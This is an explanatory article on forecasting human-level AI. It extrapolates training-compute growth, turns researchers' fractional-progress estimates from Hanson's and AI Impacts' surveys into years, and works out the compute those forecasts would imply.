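# Extrapolating compute growth to human-level AI: how long the growth would have to last, and whether the implied requirement is credible

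## What does it mean to extrapolate compute growth to human-level AI?

Extrapolating compute growth is a way of forecasting when artificial intelligence (AI) might match human ability. Developers train present-day AI models by having a computer run through a large body of examples and adjust the numbers inside the model until its output gets better. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, or compute, and the amount has risen steeply since about 2010. The forecaster assumes that the rise continues and works out what year there would be enough compute for human-level AI.

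Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers in a computer. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Each increase of one in the exponent multiplies the number by ten, which is called an order of magnitude.

Human-level AI is AI that can do roughly every cognitive task a human can. R&D World, a trade publication, defines "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in much the same way, while noting that definitions vary. The human in the comparison could be an average adult or the best specialist in each field. Definitions can also differ on whether physical work counts, and on whether a system qualifies if it can do the tasks only under supervision or only at many times a human wage. Some forecasters drop the comparison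 and write about "transformative AI", which they define by the size of its effect on society. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president Greg Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Under a loose enough definition, human-level AI already exists. Two people who agree about everything to do with computers can also give dates decades apart because they define the term differently.

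### Where the growth comes from

Training costs money, so training compute is a product of two things:

training compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

The second factor is called price-performance. For example, Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that collects data on AI development, estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the cost as around $500 million. That works out to about 10^18 FLOP, or a billion billion operations, per dollar.

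The total can therefore grow because developers spend more or because a dollar buys more, and both have happened. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated 5 November 2026, reports that the training compute of the largest language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and increasing roughly 10,000-fold. Training cost has grown 3.5x a year, and the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplying these two rates gives 5.2x a year, close to the growth in compute, though the periods differ and the close match is partly luck.

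Spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude. Older figures give the same split. A 2025 version of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* had training costs doubling every eight months (about 2.8x a year) when its figure for compute growth was around 4x a year. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to increased spending, and some of it to better hardware.

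The same growth can also be split by its physical sources. A developer can run more chips, run faster chips, or run them for longer. Epoch AI estimated that since 2018 the number of chips in a large training run has grown 1.69x a year, the length of the run 1.53x, and the speed of each chip 1.41x. More chips contributed about 40 percent of the growth, longer runs about a third, and faster chips the rest. The three rates multiply to about 3.6x, less than the 4.2x measured for compute as a whole, because many models lack data on one or more of these parts. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3x a year. Developers may also have got better at keeping their chips busy, by about 1.1x a year, but that figure is based on only 22 models.

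Running the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much, so growth from longer training is already counted in dollars spent. Training time is still worth tracking separately because it has its own limit, which Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach around 2027.

### The formula

Suppose the largest training run today uses C FLOP, and that this figure grows by a factor g every year. After t years it will be C × g^t. Call the compute requirement, the training compute at which human-level AI would become possible, R. Setting C × g^t equal to R and solving for t gives

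years needed = log(R / C) / log(g)

With base-10 logarithms, the numerator is the number of orders of magnitude still to go, and the denominator is the number covered each year.

In an example with invented round numbers, the largest run today uses 10^26 FLOP, human-level AI needs 10^32 FLOP, and compute grows tenfold a year. The gap is six orders of magnitude, so the growth would have to last six years. The table repeats the calculation for other requirements and growth rates.

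| Invented requirement | 10x a year | 5x a year | 2x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^29 FLOP | 3 years | 4.3 years | 10 years |
| 10^32 FLOP | 6 years | 8.6 years | 20 years |
| 10^38 FLOP | 12 years | 17 years | 40 years |

The wait depends on the logarithm of the compute requirement, so if compute grows 5x a year, guessing the requirement a thousand times too low makes the estimated wait only 4.3 years too short. An error in the growth rate scales the whole wait. Going from 10x to 2x a year multiplies every wait in the table by 3.3. If spending stood still, leaving only the 1.49x a year from better and cheaper chips, the six-year wait would become 35 years. Large uncertainty about the requirement is tolerable only while growth is fast.

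The formula also treats g as constant, which is a strong assumption for any trend. Epoch AI checked how well it would have worked in the recent past, starting from GPT-3, OpenAI's May 2020 model, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. If compute had grown 4x a year from there, the largest model would have taken 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 4 × 10^25 in December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra. Growth of 5x a year gives 3 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP and Gemini Ultra 5 × 10^25, so both fall between the 4x and 5x predictions.

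This is less impressive than it looks, because the 4x to 5x range came from data that included those years. A forecaster in 2020 with only the earlier data could have chosen any growth rate from 3x to 7x a year, which would have predicted between about 7 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. The right answer is in that range, but the range is a factor of ten wide after less than three years.

### What to put into the formula today

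The current growth rate of 5x a year has a 90 percent interval of 4x to 6x, which gives a range of 7.7 to 10 years in the invented example. Using data up to May 2024, the same study found that compute growth for models in the top ten by compute at release slowed around 2018, to about 4.2x a year. That figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used exceptional amounts of compute for their time. Including them lowers the growth rate after 2018 to 3.3x a year.

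Present compute, which should be an easy input to the extrapolation, has become harder to estimate. In September 2026, the largest training run for which Epoch AI had an estimate was still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, although Grok 4 had been out for at least a year. Either the trend of 5x a year has slowed, or somebody has since trained a model with around 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP and there is no public figure for it. GPT-6 Astra is an obvious candidate. Axios reported that OpenAI called it the company's largest training run ever and said it used more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training). But calculating its compute from the number of chips also requires the length of the run and the speed the chips actually reached.

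Leading developers now generally leave such details out, so outsiders have to estimate training compute. When Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, it cited the developer's own announcement as the source of the figure for only one, Inflection-2. For some of the others, it could calculate compute from the model's size and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and the length of the training run. Where those figures were missing too, it estimated compute from benchmark scores, because models trained with more compute tend to score higher. When tested on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. At growth of 5x a year, an error of that size moves the formula's date by only about six months. Epoch AI did not use the method for "reasoning" models, which include many of the most capable recent models. These do much of their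 work while answering and may not fit the same relationship between compute and scores.

It is also unclear which compute to count. The usual figure covers only the final training run, not the experiments that came before it. Epoch AI argued that by this measure GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Yet OpenAI's total compute spending on research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, company-wide compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and 3x a year at OpenAI. Those totals include the cost of serving customers, so they do not measure the cost of a single training run.

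### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

So far a FLOP has counted the same in every year, but researchers keep finding methods that reach the same performance with less compute, which forecasters call algorithmic progress. *Transformative AI and Compute* cites an early measurement by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, halved every 16 months. More recently, with the shift to reasoning models, Epoch AI roughly estimates that new techniques in the last stage of training cut the initial training needed for the same performance about tenfold. For a model like GPT-4.5, that would cut spending on initial training from around $200 million to $20 million, with about $2 million going to the last stage in either case.

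Effective compute combines the two kinds of growth by multiplying training compute by the gain from algorithmic progress since some base year. Epoch AI estimates algorithmic progress at about 3x a year, with a wide range of 2x to 6x. If training compute grows 5x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year, and the six orders of magnitude in the invented example take 5.1 years instead of the 8.6 needed with growth in training compute alone. Across the 2x to 6x range, the time is about 4 to 6 years.

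It is easy to count the gain from better methods twice. A requirement in effective compute has to be the amount needed with the base year's methods. If a forecaster has already lowered the requirement because they expect better methods, the growth rate must not include the same improvement.

Growth in compute and improvements in methods are also hard to separate. Finding better methods takes compute, because companies test many training recipes before committing to a large run, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes. The same article gives an example where raw compute was a poor guide to ability. Grok 4 had more data in its initial training than any model before it, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some suspect that it lacked the other companies' algorithmic improvements.

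### Two ways to arrive at a date

The formula links a requirement, a growth rate and a number of years. Forecasters have used it from both ends.

One way is to assume a compute requirement and solve for the date when it will be met. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines. As *Transformative AI and Compute* describes it, Cotra first estimates how much compute training a transformative model would take, partly from comparisons with biology. She then estimates how much compute a developer could afford in each future year by combining the price of compute, the willingness to spend and the gain from better algorithms. She assumes that each of the three follows a curve that is exponential at first and later flattens out, rather than one constant growth rate. An interactive model by Epoch AI works similarly, with its own estimate of the requirement and projections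 for algorithms, investment and the cost of compute. Nobody has measured the requirement, and the estimates may be badly wrong, but this kind of forecast makes the assumption explicit, so critics can examine it.

The other way is to extrapolate from researchers' estimates of progress, without using compute. Suppose researchers in some field judge that they have come a fifth of the way to human-level ability in the last ten years. At that pace, the remaining four fifths would take another 40 years. Surveys of researchers have produced forecasts of this sort.

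But compute grew during those ten years. If it doubled every year, the natural reading of "at that pace" is that it keeps doubling. Forty years of doubling multiplies compute by about 10^12, so if the largest run today is 10^26 FLOP, the forecast implies that human-level AI will arrive when the largest run reaches about 10^38 FLOP. The bottom right corner of the table above shows the same calculation in reverse, going from a requirement of 10^38 FLOP and growth of 2x a year to 40 years. The researchers never proposed that requirement and might well reject it.

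## How do researchers' estimates of past progress turn into a number of years?

The longest of these forecasts is based on a guess by Robin Hanson in *AI Progress Estimate*, a 2012 blog post. Hanson, an economist who worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, had just been to a conference on probability in AI. He guessed that over the previous twenty years the field had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human-level ability, at least in the areas he knew best. A few other attendees with twenty years in the field roughly agreed, and neither he nor they had noticed progress speeding up. If other areas of AI were similar, he wrote, there was probably "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries" at current rates.

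A judgement like this is a fractional progress estimate: a researcher's view of what share of the distance to human-level ability a subfield has covered in a given period. Turning it into years takes one division. If a subfield has covered a fraction f of the distance in T years, the whole distance takes T / f years at the same pace, and the part still to come takes

years left = T / f − T

Suppose a researcher answers that the field covered 5 percent of the distance to human-level AI (HLAI) in the past 20 years. At that rate, the whole distance takes 20 / 0.05 = 400 years, and 380 remain after subtracting the 20 that have passed. *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (from AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI researchers) counts from 2020, so it subtracts another 8 years for an answer given in 2012. That leaves 372 years, or human-level AI in 2392, which is also the median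 for everyone Hanson asked.

When the estimated fraction is small, a difference of a few percentage points can change the result by centuries. An answer of 10 percent gives 180 years, 5 percent gives 380, and 1 percent gives 1,980. It is hard to believe that anyone's impression of a field is precise enough to tell 5 percent from 10.

### Hanson's survey

Hanson kept asking the question of researchers he met at conferences, at closed workshops or after a talk, and added their answers to his post until 2017. The last column of the table applies the formula to each answer and counts from 2020.

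| Person and year | Subfield | Covered in 20 years | Pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference attendees, 2012 | Probability in AI | 5–10% | Steady | 172–372 |
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | Steady | 372 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | Steady | 172 |
| Wendy Hall, 2013 | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No answer | Over 1,973 |
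| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | No answer | 73 |
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level | No answer | 0 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Speeding up | Over 1,974 |
| Timothy Meese, 2014 | Early human vision processing | 5% | Slowing down | 374 |
| Francesca Rossi, 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slowing down | 175 |
| Margaret Boden, 2015 | None in particular | 5% | No answer | 375 |
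| David Kelley, 2015 | Big data analysis | 5% | Speeding up, last 2–3 years only | 375 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level | No answer | 0 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | Speeding up, last 5 years | 176 |
| Jeff Legault, 2016 | Robotics | 5% | Speeding up, last 5 years only | 376 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Human-understandable explanation | Under 0.5% | No answer | Over 3,977 |

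Peter Norvig's answer doesn't fit the table's format. He agreed with Cardie and Faltings, and said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in 20 years, but that answering deeper questions still had a long way to go.

The sample is about 15 people whom Hanson happened to meet, with only one person's remark for most subfields. Of the nine answers about pace, four reported acceleration, three a steady pace and two a slowdown. The summary at the top of AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) mentions only one report of acceleration, but the table below it includes all four. The median is also sensitive to small changes in the answers. If two of the five people who said 5 percent had said 10 percent, it would have dropped from 372 years to about 175.

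In 2013, Faltings told Hanson that constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in timetabling) had passed human level twenty years earlier. In the same update to his post, Hanson clarified that he wanted people to judge a field as researchers had conceived it twenty years before. This rule keeps people from redefining a field in hindsight to include only what went well. But it may understate progress when researchers abandon an approach and solve the same problems another way, because the old field then appears to have stalled.

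### The 2016 survey

AI Impacts asked for the same kind of estimate more formally in its 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which went to machine learning researchers. Respondents named the area they had worked in longest and the number of years they had worked in it. They then considered three levels of progress:

- A: the area's level when the respondent entered it
- B: its level at the time of the survey
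- C: the level at which AI software could do the area's tasks about as well as a person

Respondents estimated what fraction of the distance from A to C the area had covered so far. The period T is therefore each person's own time in the field, whereas Hanson fixed it at 20 years. AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 responses, which covered 42 subfields, and subtracted four years from each result to count from 2020.

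| Respondents | Number | Median years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| Area is machine learning as a whole | 69 | 32 | 2052 |
| Area is a narrow subfield | 70 | 44 | 2064 |
| Under 10 years in the area | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 | 2162 |

The split between broad and narrow areas needs some caution. The two groups add up to 139 people, so either AI Impacts counted some respondents twice or one of the numbers is wrong. The result is also the opposite of what we should expect, as AI Impacts points out, because machine learning as a whole includes its subfields and so should not reach human level before they do. One possible reason is that AI Impacts counted "deep learning" as a broad area. Deep learning is a method that became popular because it worked, so people who name it as their area have defined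 that area by its success, which Hanson's rule excludes.

### What the extrapolation assumes

All these dates assume that a subfield keeps the average pace its researchers have seen so far, but AI Impacts found that 67 percent of the researchers thought progress in their area was accelerating. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the published paper on the survey, reports similar figures: 65 percent saw faster progress in the second half of their career, 24 percent saw about equal progress in both halves, and 11 percent saw faster progress in the first half.

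How much this matters depends on the size of the acceleration, which the question did not cover, so the same survey answer is consistent with very different estimates of the time left. In the earlier example, a field has come a fifth of the way in ten years and has 40 years left at its average pace. Suppose it covered 5 percent in the first five years and 15 percent in the second five. At the pace of the second five years, the rest takes 27 years. If the pace keeps tripling every five years, the rest takes a little over 6.

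Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives some independent evidence on whether progress is steady. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's leading model at the time, scored 126.5 almost a year later. Anyone extrapolating from that year would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped. But by June 2026 the record was 162.5, a fairly steady rise of about 16 points a year since Claude 3 Opus. So a constant rate can fit a couple of years well but not the year before them, though GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points in either direction. The index also has no point marked as human level, so it can't be used to estimate the fraction in the formula.

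AI Impacts also assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. It says this could be wrong because a few subfields might be enough for people to call the result human-level, or because some of the necessary subfields might not exist yet. Progress in one subfield may also be a poor guide to the rest. By Faltings' and Kautz's accounts, constraint satisfaction was at or past human level by the mid-1990s, and nobody took that for general intelligence. If human-level AI needs every subfield, it has to wait for the slowest one, which in Hanson's table is almost 4,000 years away. But a general method could move many subfields forward at once, and the separate dates for each would then be of little use.

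Level C means human level at "the tasks studied in this area", and researchers tend to study tasks on which they can make progress. An area could therefore reach level C and still leave out much of what people do. The 2016 dates would then be too early for human-level AI, even if every fraction were accurate.

AI Impacts left out the four responses of 100 percent or more because it wanted to know how long the other subfields would take. Including them as zero years would move the median only two places down the ranked list of 107.

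### Why veterans' answers give longer times

Hanson asked only people with at least 20 years in their field. This explains part of the gap between the two surveys, since the same restriction raises the 2016 survey's median from 36 years to 142. AI Impacts suggests two possible reasons. Most of the progress may be recent, in which case veterans' averages include slow years that newcomers missed. Alternatively, newcomers may overestimate the significance of the progress they have seen.

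If progress has sped up and will stay fast, the newcomers' 24 years is the better estimate, and may even be too long. If the recent years were exceptional, or if newcomers overrate them, the veterans' 142 years is better.

Acceleration probably can't explain the whole gap. An estimate of 142 years implies that someone with exactly 20 years in a field answered about 12 percent. The newcomers' median of 24 years implies that someone with 5 years in the field answered about 15 percent. But the veteran's 20 years include the newcomer's 5. If both were judging the same field and agreed about where it is now and where human level is, the veteran would have to report at least as large a fraction, no matter how uneven progress had been.

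The five years are an assumption. If we assume three years instead, the newcomer's answer drops to about 10 percent and the conflict disappears, but then nearly four fifths of the veteran's progress must have come in the last three years.

Otherwise the two groups must disagree about how much their fields have achieved or how far away human level is, or they must work in different subfields. The veterans could be wrong, perhaps because they remember an earlier generation's ambitions and set the bar higher. People may also tend to answer about 10 or 15 percent regardless of the period. The formula would then automatically give veterans longer times, because for a given fraction the years left are proportional to the years already spent. The 2016 sample has only eight veterans, too few to tell which explanation is right.

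### Asking for the date directly

AI Impacts also asked the 2016 respondents when they expected "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer for a 50 percent chance was 40 years, or 36 years from 2020, which is the same figure that extrapolating the fractions gives.

The match is weaker support than it seems, because the extrapolated median depends on how many newcomers were in the sample, and other ways of asking for the date gave less consistent answers. The published forecast, which combines answers to several versions of the question, was 45 years.

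AI Impacts has repeated the survey three times since, and the forecast timelines have become much shorter. The respondent counts for the first three surveys come from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' notice of the newest survey.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
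| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) gives 2059 for the second survey, but later papers use 2060, which is why *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the shift from 2022 to 2023 as 13 years. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys. Over the eight years of the whole series, the predicted wait fell by 27 years. If the 2024 respondents are right, the published 2016 forecast was 19 years too late, and the extrapolated date of 2056 was 14 years too late.

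The newest survey was published in September 2026, but AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, before GPT-5 was released. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10 percent responded. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less and less at these venues.

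The date also depends heavily on which question is asked. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the date for a 50 percent chance that machines could automate every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than for HLMI. The gap was even larger in the 2023 survey, with 2116 for occupations and 2047 for tasks. Yet a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably also do every job. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* presents a reanalysis by Tom Adamczewski that pools the two questions. For 2023 it gives a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103, a wide range that the single headline date of 2047 doesn't show.

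Other groups surveyed in 2026 disagree even about a much narrower milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when an AI model will succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2030. The median year was 2028 for superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events, and 2037 for the public.

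Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 researchers about AGI in October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that at least matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is a looser standard than HLMI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 percent thought AGI already existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years, and 19.4 percent expected it in three to five. But 52.4 percent thought AGI required a fundamental discovery, so at least some people with short timelines are apparently not just extrapolating from current methods.

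### Scoring the distance with tests

Nobody measured the fraction in any of the fractional estimates, which is an obvious weakness. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) try to replace the researcher's impression with a test score. They define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from over a century of test results. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percent of the total and divided into narrower parts. General knowledge, for example, gives 2 percent each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. A system that scores 100 percent counts as AGI. The test doesn't cover physical skills.

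GPT-4 scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released 29 months later, scored 57 percent. Hanson's calculation can be repeated with these scores. The total rose by 30 points, or about 12 a year, and at that pace the remaining 43 points would take another three and a half years, until early 2029. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for each ability.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Years from August 2025 to full marks |
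|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | 2.4 |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | 1.0 |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | 7.3 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | Never |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% | Never |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | 3.6 |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | 1.6 |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | Never |
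| Total | 27% | 57% | 3.5 |

Extrapolating the score relies on the same assumptions as the older surveys. Under AI Impacts' rule that the median subfield represents the whole, the wait for AGI is 3 years. If AGI needs all ten abilities, as its definition requires, the extrapolation never reaches it, because three of them did not improve between the two models. The overall date of 2029 assumes that memory scores will rise as fast as mathematics scores did. A forecast of "never" is no more reliable, because an ability can stay at zero for years and then improve once somebody finds a method that works.

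The test scores still improve on the surveys, because other people can repeat the tests and the breakdown shows which abilities are missing. But the total depends on how researchers choose to weight each ability. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, considers a system that scores 90 percent on speed and zero on long-term memory storage. Speed alone would give it 9 points towards AGI, yet Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything new between sessions counts as generally intelligent.

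*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes a similar criticism, that strong abilities can hide missing ones in an average, and proposes a score that accounts for this unevenness. An extreme version would multiply the ten scores together. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each have at least one score of zero, so both would get zero overall, leaving no progress to extrapolate.

Google DeepMind's levels of AGI don't express progress as a percentage. As Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?*, "competent" AGI has to beat the median skilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "expert" AGI has to beat the 90th percentile. The 2025 version of the DeepMind paper places AI at "emerging" AGI, the level below "competent". Levels like these can show that AI has reached a threshold, but they don't measure the distance between thresholds, so they give no figure that could be divided to get a number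 of years.

People also change their minds about where the end point is. After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered no evidence or definition. Marcus is one of Hendrycks' coauthors, and Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticises him for arguing from a different list of ten requirements, taken from a bet, several of which it describes as closer to superintelligence. Moving the end point further away lowers every earlier estimate of progress, so the formula gives a longer wait even though the AI systems are the same.

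## How much compute would that many years of growth deliver?

Extrapolating a field's past rate of progress also means extrapolating the compute growth that accompanied it. If the field covered 5 percent of the distance to human level while compute grew a thousandfold, each further 5 percent would come with another thousandfold increase. Mark Xu, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in a 2021 post based on interviews with Carl Shulman, and calculated how much compute the largest training run would use by the end of each forecast. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, funded the post, but it doesn't represent the foundation's views. Hanson received a draft but did not respond.

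### The 372-year case

Hanson's survey gives a median of 372 years from 2020. Xu and Shulman split the growth in compute over that time into dollars spent and FLOP per dollar.

1. They assume that the largest training run keeps a fixed share of the world economy, so its budget grows as fast as world output, historically 3.5 percent a year. After 372 years the budget is 1.035^372, or about 360,000 times as large. They round this down to 10^5.
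2. They assume that the price of a FLOP falls tenfold every 7.7 years. There are 48.3 such periods in 372 years, so a dollar buys about 10^48 times as much compute.
3. Multiplying the two gives 10^53 times as much compute for the largest run.
4. They take GPT-3, at about 10^23 FLOP, as the frontier in 2020. The largest run therefore reaches 10^23 × 10^53 = 10^76 FLOP.

Xu and Shulman round down along the way. Without rounding, and with GPT-3's compute at 3 × 10^23, the result is about 2 × 10^77, which doesn't affect the argument. They argue that anyone who forecasts 372 years of growth at a steady pace is committed to a requirement of this size, which they consider absurd. They don't predict that anyone will build such a computer, and they acknowledge that 48 tenfold price cuts would exceed physical limits.

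The number of years isn't needed for the calculation at all. If a field covered a fraction f of the distance while compute grew by k orders of magnitude, then

orders of magnitude left = k × (1/f − 1)

With k at 3, this comes to 57 orders of magnitude if f is 5 percent, but only 27 if f is 10 percent. Hanson's own guess for f was 5 to 10 percent. Going from the low end of that range to the high end shortens the wait from 380 years to 180 and reduces the compute requirement by a factor of 10^30, because the exponent depends directly on a vague impression of progress.

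### Shah's shorter version

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, summarised the argument with a single growth rate, taking compute to have grown about 1,000-fold in 20 years. Over 372 years, or 18.6 such periods, compute would grow by a factor of 1,000^18.6, which is about 10^56. Xu and Shulman's growth factor is 10^53. Starting from GPT-3, Shah's factor would take the largest run to 10^79 FLOP, compared with their 10^76.

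Most of the difference comes from a small gap in the growth rate. Under Xu and Shulman's assumptions, the budget doubles over 20 years and a dollar buys about 400 times as much compute, so total compute grows almost 800-fold instead of 1,000-fold. Over 18.6 such periods, that gap compounds to a factor of nearly 90. The rest of the difference comes from rounding, because Xu and Shulman round down and Shah rounds up.

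Shah's summary presented 372 years as the figure such estimates imply overall. A commenter pointed out that only Hanson's informal sample gave a figure that high, and Shah agreed.

### The shorter forecasts

The table applies the same steps to the other forecasts that AI Impacts derived from the 2016 survey, again starting from 10^23 FLOP in 2020.

| Forecast | Orders of magnitude from world output | From cheaper compute | Total | Largest run at the end |
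|---|---|---|---|---|
| 372 years (Hanson's sample) | 5.6 | 48.3 | 53.9 | 7 × 10^76 FLOP |
| 142 years (2016, at least 20 years in the area) | 2.1 | 18.4 | 20.6 | 4 × 10^43 FLOP |
| 36 years (2016, everyone) | 0.5 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 32 years (2016, machine learning as a whole) | 0.5 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP |

Xu and Shulman give the first two results as 10^76 and 10^43. They don't give figures for the two shorter forecasts, so the last two rows are calculated from their assumptions.

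Although the forecasts nominally use one method, the longest is about twelve times the shortest in years and more than 10^49 times the shortest in compute. The compute in the bottom two rows is close to what developers can use now. Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The 32-year figure is 9 times that, and the 36-year figure is about 30 times. GPT-6 Astra may be closer still. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) puts its training at almost 10^27 operations, though this figure, like Grok 4's, is an outside estimate.

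### How much depends on the price trend

Nearly all the growth in the 372-year case comes from the falling price of compute, so the 7.7-year figure matters far more than the 3.5 percent. *Trends in the cost of computing* (AI Impacts, 2015) gives the same long-run estimate, based on data going back to the 1940s that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed in 2008. Their 95 percent confidence interval was 6.5 to 9.2 years. Varying only this figure across that interval gives 372-year results from about 10^69 to 10^86 FLOP. When they counted computer instructions per dollar instead of FLOP, they got a tenfold improvement every 5.6 years.

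The trend has also varied a lot over time. AI Impacts estimates that computing power per dollar grew tenfold roughly every four years over the 25 years to 2015. But for the cheapest hardware between about 2011 and 2017, it found that prices fell tenfold only every 10 to 16 years. The next table repeats the calculation at these rates, with results rounded to the nearest power of ten.

| Time for a tenfold price fall | 372 years | 142 years | 36 years |
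|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 10^122 | 10^61 | 10^33 |
| 7.7 years | 10^77 | 10^44 | 10^28 |
| 10 years | 10^66 | 10^39 | 10^27 |
| 16 years | 10^52 | 10^34 | 10^26 |

Xu and Shulman say that Hanson's survey should be matched with the trend from the two decades before 2012, because his respondents were judging that period. By that standard, 7.7 years is too slow and the four-year row is closer, which makes the implied requirement larger. Their choice of 7.7 years therefore favours the forecast they are attacking. A critic could point to the slow years after 2011 and use 16 years, but then the growth would no longer match the period in which the researchers saw their 5 percent. Even 16 years wouldn't make the long forecast credible, since 10^52 FLOP is still 10^25 times Grok 4's compute.

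A tenfold improvement every 7.7 years looks like a reasonable middle value for the future. Epoch AI found a tenfold improvement every 7.6 years for GPUs working with 16-bit numbers, a format common in AI, and every 9.8 years for the top GPUs. The more recent rate for AI chips is faster, at 1.49x a year, or tenfold every 5.8 years.

### Spending that outgrows the economy

Xu and Shulman deliberately keep spending on the largest run at a constant share of the world economy, although the share that developers spend on AI has been rising rapidly. Including that rise would increase every figure in the tables.

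A rising share of the economy could add only a limited amount of compute. Suppose a run in 2020 cost $5 million in a world economy of $100 trillion a year. Its share could rise at most 20-million-fold, or about seven orders of magnitude, before the run used up the entire economy. At that extreme, 10^76 becomes 10^83, and the 36-year figure goes from 10^28 to 10^35. A rising share therefore barely affects the argument about the long forecasts, where the numbers are already enormous, but it could completely change the result for the short ones.

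In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, found that compute in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, or grown roughly 10x a year. AI Impacts, which reports the finding but did not check the calculations, gives the total increase as more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every 18 months would have given a 12-fold increase over the same period.

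This creates a different problem for the forecasts of 36 and 32 years. Most of the 2016 respondents had spent less than ten years in their area, so part of the progress they were judging happened during this surge. If "the same pace" includes 10x growth every year, 36 years of it would take the largest run from 10^23 to 10^59 FLOP. Compute prices falling tenfold every 7.7 years would provide fewer than five of those 36 orders of magnitude. Spending would have to grow about 7.4x a year to provide the other 31. Starting from $5 million, the cost of the largest run would exceed the world's yearly output in the ninth year.

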